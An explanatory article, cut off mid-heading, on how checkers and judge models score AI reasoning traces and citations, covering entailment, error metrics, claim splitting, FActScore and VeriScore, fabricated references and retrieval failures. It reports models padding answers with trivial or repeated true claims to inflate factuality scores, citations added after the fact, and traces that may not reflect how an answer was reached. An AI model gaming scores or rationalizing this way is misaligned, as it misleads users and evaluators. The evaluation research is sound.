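# Checking AI reasoning and citations: what the tools measure and how far to trust them

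## Deciding what the checker should measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in prose, and many also write out their reasoning step by step or attach citations to their claims. Any of this can be wrong, and the wrong passages usually read as smoothly as the right ones. A checker is any tool that accepts, rejects or scores a model's claim, reasoning step or whole answer. Some checkers are a few lines of code that compare an answer with an answer key. Others are themselves language models, usually called judge models, that have been prompted or trained for the job.

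People build checkers mainly because human marking is slow and expensive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that human markers also disagree with one another. These problems are worst where marking has to run continuously, on a big public leaderboard or while a model is still in training. Developers use checkers' verdicts to rank models, to filter machine-written training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes a model toward whatever scores well. If a checker measures the wrong property, it misreports a model's quality, and training then pushes the next model toward that property.

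### From human markers to judge models

Human marking came first, and researchers still test every other method against it. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues trained annotators to decide whether a source backs up a generated sentence, and published their guidelines so that others could repeat the exercise. To save labour, researchers had already turned to formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. Their scores are repeatable, but a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. Trained classifiers improved on these formulas. They are neural networks that learn from many labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether the second text follows from the first. With judge models, developers no longer need to train a classifier for each task, because they can write the marking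 instructions in plain English.

You et al. write the judge model's job as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is whatever the developer supplies with it (such as a rubric, a reference answer or a source), and ŷ is the verdict. If the verdict depends on a fact that is in neither x nor C, such as the contents of a live web page or the result of running some code, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training. Some newer checkers are therefore agents that search, open files or run code before returning a verdict.

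### Claims, steps and entailment

A claim is a single statement from an answer that someone can check against evidence. It has to make sense by itself. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a chatbot that replies "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. Nobody can check that sentence until someone adds who was 25 and when.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer. A step is one unit of the trace that a checker can grade separately, usually a sentence, line or paragraph. The boundaries are fairly arbitrary. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that simple rules split a trace at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step depends on the formatting of the text the model learned from.

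Most checking relies on entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, as "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book". Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that logical implication is a poor definition of this relation. A contradiction logically implies every sentence, but no reader would say that it supports them all. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", because borders can move, but any sensible reader would count it as entailment. The paper instead defines one text as entailing another when a human reading the first would typically be justified in inferring the second. An older and widely cited definition depended only on what readers would infer, so it counted popular fallacies as entailments.

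This definition works better for checking sources than for checking mathematics. Korman and colleagues deliberately don't count a difficult theorem as entailed by its axioms, because the connection is a major intellectual achievement that no ordinary reader would see. A proof checker has to accept such a connection if the steps in between hold, so a classifier trained on everyday entailment applies the wrong standard to proofs.

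### Four properties that come apart

A checker could measure whether an answer is true, whether its cited source supports it, whether the written reasoning that leads to it is valid, or whether the answer depended on that reasoning rather than being reached some other way. People often confuse these, partly because all four hold in a good answer.

In an invented example, someone asks a model how many years the lighthouse at Velm was in service. It opened in 1891 and closed in 1956, so the correct answer is 65. The model's only source is a guidebook that misprints the opening year as 1881. In its trace, the model notes the 1881 opening and the 1956 closure, subtracts, and gets 65. It answers "65 years" and cites the guidebook.

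The answer is true, though only by luck: the misprint added ten years and the botched subtraction took ten away.

The guidebook does not support the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by putting "According to the source" in front of a claim and asking whether a reader would affirm the result. According to the guidebook, the lighthouse served for 75 years. The test deliberately leaves aside whether the guidebook is a good source, which its designers leave to other measures.

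The reasoning is also invalid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid trace as one whose steps are each correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The subtraction step doesn't meet this definition because it is wrong. The step that puts the opening in 1881 is false, but it accurately reports the evidence. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish groundedness (whether a step agrees with the question and the evidence supplied) from validity (whether it follows from the earlier steps without error). They also include coherence, which a trace lacks if it adds 42 to something without explaining where the 42 came from, and utility, which is whether a step helps to reach the right answer.

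Nobody can tell from reading the trace whether the answer depended on the subtraction. The model may have done the subtraction badly and copied down the result, or it may have picked up "65 years" in training and written out a subtraction it never used. Nwadike and colleagues describe a way to find out, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. A tester could alter the closing date in the trace to 1976 and let the model continue. If the answer is still 65, the trace is weak evidence about how the model got there. If the answer changes, the bad subtraction was probably a real part of the process. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) explicitly allows for this in its grading instructions, since a trace with errors in it can still be a truthful record of flawed reasoning.

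Now suppose another model reads the same guidebook, subtracts correctly and answers "75 years". The source supports the answer, the steps are valid given the source, and changing the date changes the result, but the answer is false. A citation checker should pass it, and a fact checker should fail it. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) calls such sentences "faithful but incorrect" when the source itself is wrong or out of date.

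Truth and support also differ in a less dramatic case that probably matters more in practice, when an answer adds a true detail that its reference lacks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalises the difference for tests that come with short reference answers. Under the support criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not establish. Under the truth criterion, it fails only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific factual statement that is untrue. So if the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "Canberra, home of the Australian parliament", the answer fails on support and passes on truth. Either criterion can be appropriate, depending on the task. Adding true information from outside the source is a fault in a summary of a contract but not in an answer to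 a quiz question.

Dependence has a counterpart for citations, which is whether the cited document affected the model's statement. A model may answer from memory and then look for a document that seems to agree, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call post-rationalization. In their example, a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The citation is correct and the output looks identical whether or not the model used the document. They count a citation as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, start from the same problem.

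Much of the confusion comes from the word "faithful". Lee and Hockenmaier find that it is used both for text that is consistent with its source or earlier steps, which is support or validity, and for text that accurately represents the model's internal process, which is dependence. The terms for citing are just as inconsistent. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber had to reconcile the vocabulary of 134 papers. Readers need to know which property a "faithfulness score" was designed to measure before they can draw conclusions from it.

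An answer can have all four properties and still be useless. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, and gets the reply that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. That reply is fully supported, so the benchmark separately checks whether a response meets the request and disqualifies those that don't.

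### What a checker reads and what it returns

What a checker can measure depends on what it reads. A judge model given only the question and answer can only compare the answer with what it learned in training, and a simpler program needs an answer key. Neither can assess whether a source supports the answer, because neither reads the source. Entailment classifiers read a claim and a source, and the judge models in the FACTS Grounding benchmark read a whole document and a whole response. Other tools read the full trace, including process reward models, which score each step. The judge prompt in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) includes the problem, the trace, a reference answer and other evidence, and it covers every step.

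Reading a trace cannot establish whether the answer depended on it. *FaithCoT-Bench* prompts a judge model to read a problem, a trace and an answer, and decide whether the trace reflects the internal reasoning of the model that produced it. Such a judge can catch abrupt jumps or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps, but it cannot detect a well-made rationalization, for the reason Wallat and colleagues give in their Berlin example. Detecting one requires an experiment on the model that produced the trace.

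Checkers also differ in what they return. The FACTS Grounding judges give a yes or no. *Filtered Reasoning Score* uses grades from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For factuality, a 5 means that every statement is accurate and grounded in the problem, and a 1 means major errors or wholly unsupported claims. Classifiers typically return a probability. Turning a grade or probability into a decision requires a threshold. Valjakka and colleagues, for example, count an answer as hallucinated if its entailment probability falls below 0.5. Raising that threshold would tend to catch more hallucinated answers but also wrongly flag more sound ones.

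### Counting a checker's mistakes

To test a checker, researchers run it on items that already have gold labels, meaning verdicts that they treat as true and that usually come from human experts. Suppose there are 100 items, 80 good and 20 bad, and the results are these:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad items | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

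The false acceptance rate is the share of bad items that the checker passes, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of good items that it fails, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all items that are good, here 80%. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, here 86%.

Precision is the share of accepted items that are good (72 of 78, or 92%). Recall is the share of good items that the checker accepts (72 of 80, or 90%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 91%.

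These three figures depend on which class counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Valjakka and colleagues count a hallucination as positive, so their false positive is a good answer that the tool flags. Cheng and colleagues count a fully supported response as positive, so their false positive is a bad response that the tool accepts. If rejection is the positive verdict, the same checker in the table has a precision of 14 in 22 (64%), a recall of 14 in 20 (70%) and an F1 of 67%. From here on, a positive verdict means that the checker accepts, and a false positive is a false acceptance. Some papers, including that of Cheng and colleagues, report macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which would be 79% here.

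The high base rate also inflates the checker's scores. A program that accepted everything would score 80% for accuracy and 89% for F1 on these 100 items, barely behind the real checker. Kappa corrects for this by measuring the agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance: kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). The checker accepts 78% of items and 80% of the gold labels are "accept", so chance alone would make them agree on 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 66.8% of items. Observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. The program that accepts everything gets exactly 0. For grades, quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

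Precision also changes with the share of good items in the set. If the same checker judges 20 good items and 80 bad ones with unchanged error rates, it will accept 18 of the good and 24 of the bad, so its precision drops from 92% to 43%. The false acceptance and false rejection rates carry over better to new items, as long as those are about as hard as the old ones. Someone who knows both rates can correct a raw pass rate for the checker's errors.

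Consistency is no substitute for any of this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as a measuring instrument and sets two conditions. The judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the correct verdict, such as a change of format, and it should change after one that does, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins". A program that accepts everything meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second.

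Before anyone can fill in such a table, they have to decide what makes an item good. The 75-year lighthouse belongs in the top row if good means supported and in the bottom row if it means true, and a checker built for one property will score poorly against gold labels for the other. They also have to decide what counts as one item. Cheng and colleagues fail a whole response if any claim in it lacks support, so a response with nineteen of its twenty claims supported scores zero. It would score 95% if each claim counted separately.

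## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the evidence

Before a checker can judge whether a source supports an answer, it has to identify the answer's claims and retrieve the source. It splits the text into claims, restores the context each claim lost in the split, drops claims that can't be checked, matches citations to the rest, confirms that the cited works exist, and looks for the relevant passages. Mistakes in these steps are hard to spot because the checker still returns a normal-looking score.

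### From prose to claims

Suppose an answer contains this invented sentence: "The lighthouse at Velm, the finest on the coast, opened in 1891 and closed in 1956, when the harbour silted up." A source might confirm the dates and contradict the rest, so the checker needs to split the sentence into separate claims: the lighthouse opened in 1891, it closed in 1956, and the harbour silted up in 1956. If the reader takes "when" as giving a reason, there is a fourth claim, that the lighthouse closed because the harbour silted up.

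FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of splitting by breaking a text into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two successors and reports that FActScore's splitting method only suits biographies. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) handles other subjects and rewrites each claim to remove vague references. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the neighbouring sentences while it extracts claims, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

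A claim taken out of its paragraph can lose its meaning. "It closed in 1956" needs the name of the lighthouse, and "last year" needs the date of the answer. Filling in the wrong detail can flip the verdict. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote little about Rangi and switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, adding that "she" was born in 1944 in Gisborne. A checker that replaces "she" with Rangi will test a claim the model never made, while one that replaces it with Kiri will test a claim that doesn't answer the question.

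Some of the remaining claims can't be checked. No source can settle whether the lighthouse is the finest on the coast, so the checker should drop that claim. VeriScore tries to extract only verifiable claims, but it also extracts other material. Two researchers on Amatya's team independently read 300 of its extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. In another case, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a singer's discography and marked them as supported.

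Splitting is also unstable. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. This test is strict, because most of the models averaged more than 20 claims per response and one changed claim makes two lists differ. The test also doesn't measure how much the scores changed. Still, a small difference between two models' scores may come from the splitter rather than the models.

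It can be unclear which claims a citation is meant to support. If the lighthouse sentence ends with a citation to a shipping register, the writer may have meant it to cover the whole sentence or only the part about the harbour. Suppose the register lists only the two dates. A checker that applies the citation to every claim will pass the dates and fail the harbour claim. If it applies the citation only to the nearest claim, it will still fail the harbour claim but report the dates as uncited. Neither interpretation is obviously wrong, so a citation score depends partly on a convention that the reader may never see. The problem grows in long research reports, where one citation may follow a whole paragraph.

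### Turning claims into a score

FActScore for a single answer is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

FActScore = S ÷ T

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. VeriScore calls the same fraction precision. Unlike a checker's precision, it describes the answer and takes the checker's verdicts as given.

Precision alone favours short answers, because a model can score 1 by stating a single safe fact. VeriScore therefore adds a form of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target number K:

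recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K combines precision with this recall by the usual F1 formula.

K is usually the median number of claims in the responses being compared. It represents the length of a reasonably full answer, but nobody checks whether the supported claims are the ones a full answer should contain.

| Answer | Supported | Total | K | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
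| Full answer | 16 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same answer, lower target | 16 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Very short answer | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Full answer plus ten trivial truths | 26 | 30 | 20 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Lowering K from 20 to 16 raises the score of the same full answer from 0.80 to 0.89. Amatya and colleagues found this effect in real data while testing five published methods for training models to be more factual, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored one fixed set of responses using the values of K that different pools of models would have produced. For the untrained model's biographies, F1@K was 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The low K came from a pool that included five models trained with variants of a method called FAITH. After training, these models answered in only a few words, which lowered the median.

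The best of the five training methods improved on the untrained model's biography score by only about 0.01, a tenth of the difference that the choice of K could make. After the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, that method's gain was 0.017, which was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23, the median after they added one more training run to the pool. F1@K scores from papers that used different values of K are therefore not comparable.

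Answers with no claims also need a rule, since their precision would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Amatya and colleagues count it as zero. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general fact-seeking instructions, FAITH averaged about 0.1 claims per answer, and its precision under this rule was 0.101. When they left out the empty answers, it rose to 0.781. The other models scored between 0.58 and 0.62 with empty answers counted as zero, so the choice of rule determines whether FAITH looks like the worst method or the best. Counting empty answers as zero penalizes a model for honestly declining to answer, but a model that answers only when it is sure benefits if they are left out. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score, which at least lets readers see whether refusals could be affecting it.

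Even the method of averaging affects the precision score. The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported, or 43%. Its reported precision was 35% because the researchers averaged the precision of each response, so a bad answer with five claims counted as much as a good one with fifty.

### Padding with trivial and repeated claims

The last row of the table shows how easily both measures can be raised. Adding ten obvious truths to the answer increases precision from 0.80 to 0.87 and F1@20 from 0.80 to 0.93, even though the four unsupported claims remain.

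Models do pad their answers this way. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The claims were supported, and the answer scored 0.93 for factuality on a scale where 1 is nearly perfect. Repetition also earns credit. In another biography, VeriScore separately credited two claims that the subject was a community leader, which differed only because one mistakenly used "an" instead of "a". Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies from each model that wrote at length.

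The obvious remedy is a relevance filter, which removes claims that don't answer the question before scoring. SAFE had one, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because they thought it removed too many verifiable claims. Amatya and colleagues put a filter back, using a language model to label relevance, and precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that wrote at length.

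In their human check, on the claims where the two annotators agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. This gives some support to both positions. Padding inflates scores, but the filtered scores overstate the effect, and the filter discards many good claims. The filter also doesn't remove repeated claims, since a relevant claim is still relevant the second time. A checker has to merge duplicates in a separate step.

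### Confirming that the source exists

Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist. For web links, the basic test is to request the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch ran this test on links from ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). When a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They called a dead link hallucinated if the archive had no copy, and stale if it had one, since the page must once have existed.

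Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to load, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest share of hallucinated links, at 3.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a long report with citations, had the highest, at 13.3%.

The proportion of dead links that are stale rather than hallucinated can indicate where they came from. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, which suggests that they made up the addresses that failed. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as you would expect if it had retrieved real pages through an out-of-date index. These results may not hold for newer models.

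Gaps in the archive can inflate the hallucination rates, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. It is therefore doubtful that the rates are lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues describe them. The researchers did guard against another source of false alarms. Many academic publishers block automated visitors with a 403 error code, which a simpler checker would report as a dead link. In a second test, on three later models, 6.6% to 17.0% of links returned this code, and an audit with a real browser engine found 99.7% of such pages live. Reddit also limits automated requests, and counting its pages as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

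Rao and colleagues also gave models a link-testing tool and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. A working link only shows that a page exists at the address, so a model that replaces a dead link with a live one may not have found better evidence.

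Books and papers are harder to check, because the checker has to match a title, authors, venue and year against databases. It is also less clear how often these references are invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a commercial detection service, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, or about 1%. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, but that ratio depends on how the test set was built, so it doesn't show how common faulty references are.

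The CiteAudit data are more useful for showing how often checkers reject genuine works. In addition to the references from manuscripts, Shi and colleagues took 3,586 clean records from bibliographic databases and altered such records to make 2,500 fakes. The table shows how many genuine references each checker wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Clean database records (of 3,586) | References from manuscripts (of 2,889) |
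|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 (0%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| GPTZero | 623 (17%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,364 (94%) | 756 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 511 (14%) | 412 (14%) |
| Shi and colleagues' own system | 136 (4%) | 149 (5%) |

The two sets give clearly different results for genuine references, although Shi and colleagues argue that the sets are consistent and point out that GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in each. GPT-5.2 went from wrongly flagging no genuine references to flagging nearly half, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a long way in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that the models didn't reliably search the web even when instructed to, which Shi and colleagues noticed when they watched the models work in a chat interface.

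Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of checkers on 1,119 references, just over half of them faulty. The false rejection rate, which they call the false positive rate because they count a flag as a positive result, ranged from 4% to 70%. The program with the 4% rate only looks up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry, and it caught just 22% of the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones.

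Some models raised more false alarms when they could search databases. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of faulty references, up from 84%, but wrongly flagged 48% of genuine ones, up from 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern with a different lookup tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a record, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

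Many models also wrongly reject recent papers, because they treat papers they never saw in training as fabricated. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 41% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024–2025.

These rates matter because most references are real. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of invented references for a conference, which would be 20 in every 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of those 20 but also flag about 158 of the 980 genuine references, so roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Kim and colleagues' own two-stage system caught 99% of invented references and wrongly rejected 4% of genuine ones. They treat that result as an upper limit because they developed the system's first stage alongside the benchmark.

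There is also no agreed definition of an invented reference. Editors can disagree, for example, about whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue is a hallucination or a careless citation. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changes which checker ranks first.

### Finding the passage

Once the checker has one or more sources, it has to find the few passages that are relevant to the claim. Older search methods such as TF-IDF and BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each text into a list of numbers and finds passages whose numbers are close to the claim's, so it can match "suppresses" with "inhibits". Hybrid systems combine the two rankings. A judge model then reads the top few passages.

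If the search doesn't return the right passage, a true claim gets the same score as a false one. VeriScore sorts claims into supported and unsupported, and only supported claims count towards S. A claim that the evidence contradicts and a claim for which the search found nothing both add one to T and nothing to S. The checker has no good way to distinguish a true claim whose evidence the search missed from a claim about something that never happened, because the search results look the same in both cases.

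Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about twenty points lower for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. If that proportion held for the full answer in the earlier example, its precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.32. A low score may therefore mean that the subject is obscure or the collection is small.

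Some fact-checking benchmarks keep a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. This preserves the distinction in the final verdict, but that verdict can still result from a poor search or a cautious judge. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They took 293 claims from three benchmarks: FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which draw on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims and web evidence. They checked each claim twice with the same judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The first time, the system searched a tiny store of little besides the evidence human annotators had used. The second time, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or the claim's full collection of archived web pages.

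With the tiny stores, a single hybrid search gave the judge all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. With the full collections, accuracy fell to 62%, 57% and 36%. The next table groups the errors on claims that had evidence by the first step that failed.

| What went wrong | Tiny stores | Full collections |
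|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence there, but search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Search found it, but the judge never received all of it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had the evidence and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC, the researchers traced the annotators' written answers in the tiny stores but only the cited web pages in the full collections, and the text retrieved from a page may not include the relevant paragraph. The judge may also have based some verdicts on evidence that nobody had annotated.

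All the extra errors in the table come from AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, the system made 27 errors on claims with evidence in both conditions. Accuracy there fell because of the claims labelled "not enough information". On FEVER, the system got 24 of 34 such claims right with the tiny store and 6 with all of Wikipedia. The tiny store often held nothing on the subject, so the judge answered "not enough information". The full collection supplied pages on the right topic, and the judge mostly called the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified those verdicts, so some of the "not enough information" labels could be wrong.

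A few months earlier, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, had attributed more of the errors to retrieval. They compared judges that read retrieved evidence with the same judges reading gold evidence, the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. Across four benchmarks, gold evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 points. On ClimateCheck, which matches social media posts to scientific abstracts, the larger Llama model was 19 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none, and the smaller one was 24 points less accurate. The posts are full of slang and hashtags and share few words with the abstracts, and the top five results from TF-IDF contained only 8% of the relevant abstracts.

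They repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It scored 81% with no evidence, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with gold evidence. The 38% probably overstates the harm done by retrieved evidence. Without evidence, the model could draw on its training data, quite possibly including published fact-checks of the same claims. When it is given irrelevant passages and answers "not enough information", it is doing what a grounding check requires, even though the benchmark marks it wrong. On 55 ClimateCheck claims the differences were smaller, with scores of 69%, 60% and 71% in the same order.

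The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Usmanova and colleagues used word-matching search for these comparisons, while Pavlíček and colleagues used a stronger hybrid system that found most of the annotated Wikipedia evidence even in the full collection. Both found large losses on AVeriTeC, where the evidence is scattered across the web. So retrieval is probably the main problem for real-world claims on the open web, and a better judge may help more where the collection is tidy and the search is decent. The evidence for improving the judge comes largely from one small model and fewer than 300 claims.

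Searching more has not helped much so far. Pavlíček and colleagues let the model plan questions, ask for missing facts or run its own searches, and none of these methods recovered more than a few points of the accuracy lost in the full collections. Their search agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one but gave the judge complete evidence for fewer claims. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below a single search, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Usmanova and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 request a second round of searching. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on AVeriTeC and fell from 60% to 56% on ClimateCheck.

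## Judging whether a source supports a claim

Once the checker has a passage, it must judge whether the passage supports the claim. Small entailment classifiers and judge models make most of these judgments. Both need a rule for passages that support only part of a claim, and another for claims with several citations.

### Full support, partial support, contradiction and silence

Suppose an answer states that the lighthouse at Velm opened in 1891 and closed in 1956. A shipping register with both dates fully supports the claim. A plaque with only the opening date supports part of it. A guidebook with a misprinted date contradicts it. A history of the local fishing fleet that gives neither date neither supports nor contradicts it.

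*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used three grades. (TREC is a series of public evaluations of search systems, and RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes its answer from passages a search engine supplies.) A sentence gets full support if the cited passage backs all of it, partial support if the passage backs some of it, and no support otherwise. A sentence without a citation automatically gets no support. These grades don't distinguish a passage that contradicts part of a sentence from one that doesn't mention that part, so the guidebook, with its wrong opening year and right closing year, would get the same "partial" as the plaque.

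Entailment classifiers traditionally label a claim as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones. Many newer checkers combine contradiction and neutral into one label. *MiniCheck* (2024) did so because contradictions were rare in its test data. The distinction matters when repairing an answer, since a contradicted claim probably needs correcting, while an unsupported one may only need a better source.

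Partial support is easy to miss in a fluent sentence. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a model summarises an interview by writing that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour; about weather he said "I understand". The interview supports three of the summary's four facts, but not the claim that experts disagree about weather, and the checker has to combine two remarks to notice this.

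In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) also asked checkers to name the kind of error, such as a wrong entity, a reversed cause and effect, or a detail the source never mentions. GPT-5 averaged 49% across the categories, against 92% for the best of the researchers' own small models. But those models had trained on errors generated by the same procedure as the test errors. On FRANK, an older collection of errors in summaries, the researchers scored only whether a checker noticed an error, and the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points (77.2% against 76.5%).

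### Combining several citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the ALCE benchmark and with it two scores that later work has built on. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if an entailment model finds that text P entails statement s, and 0 if not. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C:

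- Citation recall is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c in C is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.
- Citation precision is 1 for each citation that is not irrelevant, provided the statement's recall is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The benchmark averages recall over statements and precision over citations. Suppose the lighthouse sentence cites the plaque (opening date only), a newspaper (closing date only) and a leaflet with neither date. Together they support the claim, so recall is 1. Removing either the plaque or the newspaper would leave one date unsupported, so both count as relevant. The leaflet doesn't support the claim by itself, and the other two sources support it without the leaflet, so the leaflet counts as irrelevant and precision is 2/3.

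If the shipping register, which has both dates, replaces the leaflet, the plaque and the newspaper each become irrelevant. Neither can establish the whole claim alone, and in each case the other two passages establish it without that source. Precision drops to 1/3 even though the citations have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. It also does so when no passage gives the closing date, because recall is then 0 and so is the precision of every citation, including the plaque's.

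*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that this definition can penalise extra citations too heavily and that some statements need no citation. The first objection applies mainly to sources that support only part of a claim. If two passages each support the whole claim, citing both does not lower precision. Gao and colleagues intended this, because human writers also cite redundant sources for important claims.

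Other checkers combine sources differently. MiniCheck compares the claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any single document is enough. The plaque and the newspaper would fail as a pair, although they pass under ALCE. The MiniCheck paper says users could join the documents first, but found this unnecessary in the datasets it studied. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1 and partial support 0.5. If one sentence has partial support, a second has full support and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. To save money, they judged only the first citation of each sentence, so their scores don't measure support spread over several passages.

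ALCE's automatic scores agreed with human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. A system that copies out the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores even if it doesn't answer the question, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately. According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later researchers proposed replacing the entailment model with a language model, and a successor called ALiiCE applies the two scores to single claims instead of sentences.

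### How a small classifier decides

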